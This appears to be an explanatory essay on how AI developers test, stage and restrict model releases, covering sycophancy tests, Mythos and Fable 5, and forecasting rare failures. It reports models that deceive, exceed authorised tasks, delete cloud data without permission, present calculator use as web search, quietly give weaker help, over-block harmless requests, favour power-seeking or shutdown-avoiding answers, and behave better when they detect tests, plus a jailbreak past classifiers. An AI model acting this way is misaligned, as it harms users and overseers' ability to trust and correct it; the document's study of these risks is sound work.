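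It can be difficult to tell from individual cases how much harm a chatbot caused. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. A drug had caused his illness, but the chatbot could still have made it worse or delayed his treatment. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These reports justify precautions, but they cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

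### What OpenAI now tests before release

After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

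These tests use conversations that OpenAI selects because models are likely to handle them badly. An automated grader checks whether each response meets the company's guidelines.

| Test | Earlier GPT-5 | GPT-5 after the October 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

Choosing hard cases lets a developer study rare conversations without waiting for them to occur. But the 8% failure rate on the first test is not an estimate of how often real conversations about psychosis go wrong, because the test cases are much harder than average. It is also uncertain what counts as a good response, since clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. They still found 39–52% fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which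 supports the company's claim of improvement.

Tests of single responses can miss problems that build up gradually. In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Bing's behaviour had also degraded in long conversations in 2023. OpenAI's later tests include long conversations, and in 2026 it described new tests that simulate extended discussions of mental health. It has also developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In internal testing, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary chats worse, but a separate test is needed to show whether they protect people in danger.

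Commercial pressure still favours models that people return to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had also made people more likely to return daily. A team trying to meet such a goal could therefore choose a model with the same fault again, unless poor results on tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance can take priority over good usage figures.

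## Restricted access to frontier models, from GPT-2 to Mythos and GPT-5.6

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the new version reached everyone within two days. Developers often release a model more slowly, to one access tier at a time, when they fear that people will misuse it. An access tier is a group of users, usually vetted, who may use a given model or a given level of its abilities. A small tier limits the harm a model can do, but it also limits what the developer learns about how the model will behave in general use.

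### GPT-2's four stages

GPT-2 was a language model that continued any text a user typed. OpenAI released it over nine months of 2019 in four versions, each larger than the last as measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Month in 2019 | Release |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million parameters, with sample outputs from all four sizes |
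| August | 774 million parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters |

OpenAI mainly feared disinformation, and published the samples partly to help people learn to detect machine-written text. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the company's aim of giving people "time to assess the properties of these models". Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared larger versions with a few outside research groups.

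Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), found no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey, people gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest. Outside researchers showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

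The most useful of these findings came from researchers testing for a particular harm. The lack of observed misuse is much weaker evidence, because anyone could download the released versions and run them privately. OpenAI had no record of what people did with them, and propagandists had no reason to disclose their use. OpenAI also could not take back a version once people had copied it.

Each stage also tested a weaker model than the next. If a dangerous ability appears only in the largest version, nine months of testing the smaller ones will not reveal it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their strongest models on computers they controlled, so they could record use and withdraw access. They could also give more people access to a model without making it more capable.

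### Three restricted releases in 2026

All three of these arrangements were responses to models that had become very good at finding weaknesses in software.

| Arrangement | Began | First users | Access widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | 5 February | Verified individuals and a limited set of organisations | From 14 April, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
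| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations | From 2 June, to about 150 more |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview | 26 June | A small group of partners whose names OpenAI gave the government | 9 July, to the public |

Cybersecurity requests are hard to judge by their content, because someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may own the program or want to attack it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that restrictions on such requests had hindered legitimate work. The company therefore reduced refusals for people who verified their identity, while using automated classifiers to monitor for suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

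In April, OpenAI added higher tiers for people willing to prove they worked in cyber defence. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less and could help analyse a compiled program without its source code. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company may limit access where it cannot see how people use the model, such as for customers whose data it has agreed not to keep. OpenAI also says it has refined what its models refuse, but it is unclear how much of that refinement came from trusted users rather than its own tests.

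Anthropic was more selective with Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations and the launch partners could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws, or to simulate attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The organisations that joined in June had to meet its security requirements first. That month, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to help detect misuse.

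By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures for them show how much work remained after the model found a flaw.

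| Step | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as that severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 findings went to maintainers without a full check, at the maintainers' request. Of the 1,752 findings that reviewers checked, 91% were real flaws, although many were less severe than the model had estimated. This is good evidence that the model's findings are useful. But people had to confirm, report and fix each flaw, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Faster discovery mostly added to the backlog of flaws awaiting this work, much as extra beta users add to a developer's backlog when it cannot trace the reports it already has.

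Anthropic learned a lot from the partners' work about weaknesses in other people's software and about the model's accuracy, but much less about how the public would use such a model, because the partners were security teams doing a specific job.

The GPT-5.6 preview, by contrast, was limited at the government's request, because a planned framework for early access was not ready when OpenAI wanted to release the model. President Trump had called for the framework in an executive order on 2 June, and under it companies could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. TechSpot, citing a report by The Information, describes stronger control, with the administration giving approval case by case.

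The admitted partners could use GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's API and Codex, its coding agent. Classifiers checked the model's output as the model generated it. In higher-risk cases, the system could pause a response while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and OpenAI could then examine other activity on the account. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview was partly a test of whether legitimate users could do their normal work despite these checks.

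A short preview is well suited to that question. If 1,000 people each made 40 requests a day, they would make 520,000 requests in the 13 days before the public release. If the safeguards wrongly blocked one request in 1,000, OpenAI would see about 520 examples. But a failure that occurred once in 10 million requests would have only about a 5% chance of happening during the preview.

The delay also gave OpenAI time for tests that didn't depend on the preview's users. It had already run an automated search for ways around its safeguards, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, and human testers planned two more weeks of work. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*. The release alone does not show whether the preview's users had found anything important.

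### How Fable 5 was launched and withdrawn

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic opened a version of its restricted technology to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had earlier considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a model. That day it released two products built on the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for the public with strong safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners with fewer.

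Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions in its early data never used this fallback.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", someone who gets a little way past the classifiers should still reach only material that poses little danger. The drawback is that more people with legitimate requests get the weaker model.

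Testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before launch without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower techniques and, eventually, a universal one. It hoped to make the most serious jailbreaks hard to develop and to detect their use quickly.

Researchers at Amazon then reported a narrower technique that got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The US government learned of the report, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

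Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no specific details and that the demonstration involved minor, previously known flaws. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow bypasses, so recalling a model over any one of them would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same tasks. Several could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same demonstration. This is strong evidence that the reported examples gave attackers little new help, but it does not by itself show that the technique would have failed on harder tasks. Three days after launch, the government could reasonably have worried that it would succeed on them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to the new model, and that government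 researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations, which the government approved on 26 June. Restoring access was easier for a restricted product because Anthropic knew who its users were.

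A 99% block rate protects better against accidents than against repeated attacks. An ordinary user who stumbles on the technique once will almost certainly fail, but if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, but the same arithmetic applies to any safeguard against more dangerous requests. The developer has to notice the repeated attempts, which is one reason Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days.

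The dispute was also about how bad a bypass must be before a company should withdraw a model. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, with four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily other people can discover it

Amazon's finding would score low on the first, based on Anthropic's evidence. The scale would let a company and a government identify where they disagree, though people could still disagree about how to weigh a weak technique that anyone can use against a powerful one that takes weeks of expert work.

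### What public access added

The Mythos partners could not have revealed the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards through their ordinary work, because they used a version with fewer safeguards. Their two months of use barely tested the classifiers that the public would encounter. A long record of restricted use is weak evidence about a public product with different safeguards.

But the flaw is weak evidence that finding such problems requires millions of users. Researchers at a large technology company found it, and Amazon's cloud business was a Glasswing partner. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether they used the public release or earlier access. Either way, a modest number of skilled people with access to the finished product, including its safeguards, might have been enough.

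The public launch did bring quick objections to another feature. When users asked for help building highly capable AI, Fable 5 at first gave weaker help without telling them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic quickly changed it so that users would know when the model refused or passed on such a request. Vetted security teams had little reason to test this limit. Measuring the model's error rate more precisely would not have settled the objection, because it was also about what customers were entitled to know.

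Users also complained that the safeguards blocked too much. A large and varied group has a clear advantage in finding these mistakes, because harmless requests can resemble dangerous ones in many ways. The classifier that fixed the reported flaw made this problem worse by flagging more ordinary coding and debugging, so Anthropic needed further use to find out which kinds of work it was interrupting.

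Publicity also brings disputed reports. Shortly after launch, another outsider claimed to have broken the safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the result was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Experts must spend time assessing each claim, even if it proves mistaken. Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to submit possible bypasses and created a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

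### The limits of a vetted pool

Skilled users notice subtle faults and can often describe exactly what they did and reproduce the result. Cloudflare's security team found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and could compare the model's false alarm rate with that of human testers. By contrast, when a user in India reported Bing's abusive replies in 2022, a support agent did not understand the complaint.

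The same selection leaves out many kinds of ordinary use. Some of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from power, water, healthcare and other sectors that Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says were not well represented at first. If the model had handled hospital software badly, the original group might have used it for years without discovering the problem. Even the larger group included few of the students, hobbyists and small businesses that use a public chatbot.

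Vetting also removes the people whose behaviour the developer most needs to understand before a public release. Suppose one user in 100,000 is determined and skilled enough to defeat the safeguards. A random group of 5,000 users would have about a 5% chance of including such a person, and a group vetted for trustworthiness should have a lower chance. A group of 200 million would include about 2,000. Hired testers who imitate attackers are a much better substitute than a larger group of honest customers, but they may lack an attacker's time, motives or particular expertise.

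Other problems come from the combined actions of many users. Open-source maintainers were already struggling with the number of AI-generated reports when Mythos Preview had about 50 partners. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need access to such tools eventually. Each partner could find the model accurate and easy to control, even if together they sent maintainers far more reports than they could read.

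### Restricted access for different purposes

A restricted tier can succeed even if the developer learns little about the model from it. Whom to admit, and when to admit more people, depends on the tier's purpose.

| Main purpose | Whom to admit | When to widen access |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how the model behaves | People like its later users | After enough use to find and fix common faults |
| Limit misuse | People with a legitimate need | When safeguards or identity checks are strong enough |
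| Give defenders time | People who maintain important software | When they have fixed the most serious flaws |

Mythos Preview was mainly meant to give defenders time, and Trusted Access for Cyber was mainly meant to limit misuse. With the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI wanted to learn whether its checks obstructed legitimate work, while the administration, according to TechSpot's summary, wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats. Users chosen to satisfy the government would not necessarily be the best group for OpenAI's test.

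Companies can easily mistake success at one of these aims for evidence about another. If no vetted user attacks anyone for six months, the vetting may be working well, but the company would learn almost nothing about what unvetted users would do. A test group that closely resembled the public would help the company find faults but would not keep a dangerous model away from criminals.

The move from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 illustrates the difference. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that no developer, to its knowledge, had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, saying its safeguards were now strong enough. Both statements could be true if the final tests finished that week. But Anthropic evidently did not wait for maintainers to fix the serious flaws it had reported, since they had patched only 75 of the 530 reported by late May.

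In principle, defenders could keep their head start after 9 June because Fable 5 would not help the public find the same flaws. The head start therefore depended on the classifiers, which is partly why a narrow bypass mattered so much. Waiting for every patch was also risky, because Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without good safeguards.

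Anthropic has since found a way to widen access to some of the model's results without widening access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give customers only a set output, such as a suggested patch, so customers cannot use them to ask for an attack. This is a sensible way to help more defenders, but Anthropic learns little from it about what those customers would do with the model itself.

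In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of verified access for security teams. Its newest restricted model, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also open to vetted life scientists. OpenAI makes similar distinctions, and both companies benefit commercially from them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

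RUSI argues that the problem is less the tiers themselves than who sets them, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those left out. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan object to the government's role on similar grounds. OpenAI also said that such government control over access should not become the long-term default. If a company keeps secret how it chose its test group, outsiders also cannot judge how far the results apply to anyone else.

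### Faults that developers find without a public release

Some serious faults are common enough for a developer to find before outsiders use the model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

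OpenAI discovered this without needing millions of users. If a model exceeded its authority in one of every 200 test tasks, 600 independent tasks would give testers a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Testers can also choose tasks in which a model is more likely to exceed its authority. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but it was measuring the relevant behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra and stopped the release because of the result.

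A poor test result still does not always stop a release. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI found that the models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended in coding tasks, including by taking actions the user had not asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the absolute rates were low. That may be a reasonable judgment, but a low rate can produce many incidents once a model is heavily used, including by the company's own staff.

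In November 2026, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. The report said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

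The case for internal use is strongest when the main danger is misuse by outsiders. Criminals cannot send requests to a model that only employees can reach, and the company can record everything the model does. But staff may give the model access to valuable code, or to the systems that train and monitor other models. If the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, a mistake it makes during internal use could do more damage than the same mistake in a customer's chat.

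Internal exposure can be large too. If 5,000 employees each gave a model 40 tasks a day, and it seriously exceeded its permissions once in every million tasks, there would be a serious incident about once every five days. The company might detect them quickly if it monitored the model well, but fewer outsiders could challenge its judgment. The researchers and customers who objected to Fable 5's hidden limits could do so only because Anthropic had released it.

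## Forecasting a language model's rare failures before release

A company that gives a new model only to its staff or a vetted group still has to judge how the model would behave with everyone else. Ordinary tests are usually too small to produce a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries, but a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce it 10,000 times daily. Researchers have tried to forecast such failures either by measuring how close the model comes to failing on each test query or by rerunning real conversations from an earlier model with the new one.

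### How likely each query is to cause a failure

An ordinary test gives the model each query once and records whether the answer was bad. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal on the first attempt might get dangerous instructions on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries can both pass a single test even if their elicitation probabilities are 1 in 50 and 1 in a billion.

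Measuring this probability by repeating the query and counting failures is slow. If a query fails once in 10,000 attempts, it takes about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, so testing 1,000 such queries would take 30 million. Jones and colleagues mostly used a faster method, which was to write a specific harmful sentence in advance and calculate the model's probability of producing it from the probabilities it assigns to each token. This takes a single pass through the model, but it ignores all other wordings of the same information.

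They forecast three things about a deployment of n queries:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among them
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad answer if users ask each query once

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

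In a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest one represents the top 0.1%, and the tenth riskiest marks the edge of the top 1%. A deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include one from the top 0.001%, which the test is unlikely to contain. The method uses how risk rises among the test's ten riskiest queries to estimate how risky that query would be.

It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

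ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. For each of the ten highest scores, the method takes the share S of test queries that score at least as high, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of that share:

ln S = aψ + b

Among n queries, the riskiest should have roughly the score that only one query in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n gives that score, and reversing the first formula turns it back into a probability:

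ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

pₙ = e^(−e^(−ψₙ))

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, p is 1 in 100,000 at the edge of the riskiest 1% and 1 in 10,000 at the edge of the riskiest 0.1%. The factor is then 0.8.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
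|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 11.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 7.4 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.9 | 1 in 360 |

Even the riskiest of 100,000 queries would rarely cause a failure by itself. But if users sent each query once, the riskiest 1% together would have about a 6% chance of causing at least one failure. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous.

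In many kinds of data, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, which produces a straight line on this plot. They argue for this partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. If the scores follow one of the other patterns, the line will bend, and the forecast will get worse the further it extends.

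### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed deployments large enough to contain rare failures but small enough to measure. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a model write 100,000 queries on each, designed to extract harmful information. Using four Claude models, they then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

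Their forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 2 means the forecast was off by a factor of 100.

| Measure | Gumbel method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
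| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The simpler method does badly because the shape of its curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, which reveal little about the most dangerous ones. Its forecasts are also too low, which is more harmful than being too high because a developer may then release a model that isn't ready.

The Gumbel method's misses could be very large. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so many of these misses would matter little in a small deployment, but they could matter a lot over billions of queries. For a deployment of 10,000 queries, raising the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error from a factor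 of about 140 to about 20.

A smaller experiment did not use the shortcut. It sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers at least 100 times per query and counted the answers that contained a key piece of harmful information. In some trials, no test query produced such an answer more than half the time, but at least one deployment query did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those trials.

### Forecasting power-seeking choices

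A model can also misbehave without anyone trying to make it. Companies that build products on a language model give it standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and an unusual prompt might change its behaviour in ways the company did not intend. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They used these prompts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or moving its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or important information elsewhere. In one question, the model had to choose between analysing data for a government agency's existing policies and creating new policies that would reshape how the agency governs.

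The elicitation probability here is the chance that the model picks the misaligned answer under a given system prompt. Forecasts of the highest such probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors were 14 and 18 points respectively when no prompt in the test had made the model favour the misaligned answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

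The difference was much greater for forecasts of how many system prompts would lead the model to make the misaligned choice. The Gumbel method was wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, and the simpler method by a factor of more than 12,000. But the two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does in more open-ended situations.

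### What the forecasts assume

In all these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same source, so only the number of queries changed. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could meet this condition by drawing test queries from past use or from a small beta. This works only while later users resemble the earlier ones.

Failures caused by attackers are harder to forecast because attackers adapt. The model that wrote the hostile queries did not receive the target's answers. A real attacker who gets a partial answer can rewrite the query to get the rest, and will reach the most dangerous queries much sooner than someone choosing at random. The forecast is therefore better suited to accidental failures and unsophisticated misuse than to determined attacks.

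The developer also has to recognise the behaviour in an answer, which is easy for a named chemical but much harder for something like GPT-4o's flattery. A developer cannot use elicitation probabilities to forecast a behaviour it has not thought to define.

The largest extrapolation in the worst-query experiments was from 100 queries to 90,000. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but they could not check it at that scale. The line also depends on only ten queries, so a different random sample of test queries can produce a noticeably different forecast.

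### Consistency on easy questions

Average scores hide large differences between queries, even on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people usually find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. They collected six answers to each question from 18 models, then estimated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would be right on all 16 tries, four at each variant in a group.

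| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Across all 18 models, about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

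If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same independent 2.2% chance of error on every try, it would get all 16 tries right only 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. In the terms of Jones and colleagues, those questions had elicitation probabilities near one and most of the others had probabilities near zero, so the 2.2% average describes neither group.

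Small changes to a question could make models fail much more often. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three variants produced only 11 wrong answers in total. A tester who had written only those three would have concluded that most of the models could do the task.

These error rates don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People answered the original version of each question correctly 91% of the time. Six tries are also far too few to find a rare failure, since a model that answers a question correctly all six times could still fail it up to 39% of the time, at 95% confidence.

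### Finding realistic examples

To fix a rare behaviour, a developer needs examples of it as well as an estimate of its frequency. Collecting 100 examples of something that happens once in 100,000 answers would take about 10 million answers. The developer could instead instruct the model to misbehave, but those examples might look nothing like the ones it produces without being told to.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared ways of producing realistic examples efficiently. They used a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million short answers to each of 20 real user prompts, and labelled all one billion answers for seven simple features, such as a swear word or a Chinese character. This gave them genuine examples of behaviours that occurred in about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 answers. In 21 tasks, they then measured whether each method's examples were ones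 the model would plausibly produce on its own, and whether they covered the range of genuine examples.

No method produced realistic examples with little compute. Writing system prompts that provoked the behaviour took little compute, but the examples stopped getting much closer to genuine ones after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training the model on genuine examples kept improving the results and caught up after about a million runs, but it requires finding those examples first, which is the work that the methods are supposed to avoid. None of the more sophisticated training methods clearly did better. Xun and colleagues deliberately chose an easy setting, with answers of at most 50 tokens and behaviours that a program can recognise from the text, so unauthorised actions by an AI agent would probably be harder to reproduce.

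Public use makes rare failures easier to observe. A service with 300 million sessions would produce about 3,000 real examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, but its users would experience those failures.

### Replaying real conversations

The replay method of Williams and colleagues can also forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The model writes the next reply in a random sample of stored conversations, and automated graders measure the frequency of known kinds of misbehaviour. A separate audit searches for new kinds. If OpenAI releases the model, it can use the same graders to check the forecast against real use.

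OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. The paper reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

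Replay worked best when a new model's behaviour had changed substantially. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which were built from prompts that had caused problems before. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, but a developer does not know in advance which categories those will be.

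The forecast seriously underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Those differences should be easier to fix than changes in what users ask. The audit could also find the calculator use in replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, so replay could have revealed it before that model's release.

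Models increasingly detect tests and may behave better in them than in real use, so forecasts of failure rates based on obvious tests can be too low. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and 99–100% of traditional tests as tests.

Replay is much weaker for very rare failures. OpenAI says replay cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting the estimate for this, but that requires some idea of which conversations are risky.

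Outsiders can use a version of this method without a company's private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three recent OpenAI models, their estimates were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates. But errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, which are uncommon in the old conversations.

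### Simulating agents at work

An AI agent is harder to replay because it acts on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites. If the new model had access to the real files and websites, it might delete somebody's data during the test. The bank Nubank therefore tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers and uses stand-ins for any tools that could change an account. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that 100 simulated conversations take under ten minutes and have exposed failed tool calls. The simulations do not test how the bank's real systems would respond, so Nubank still evaluates its agents with real customers.

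OpenAI uses another language model to imitate the tools, giving it a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed its own employees' coding tasks this way. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. This is encouraging, but it doesn't cleanly test a forecast made in advance, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also could not fairly check its previous forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation.

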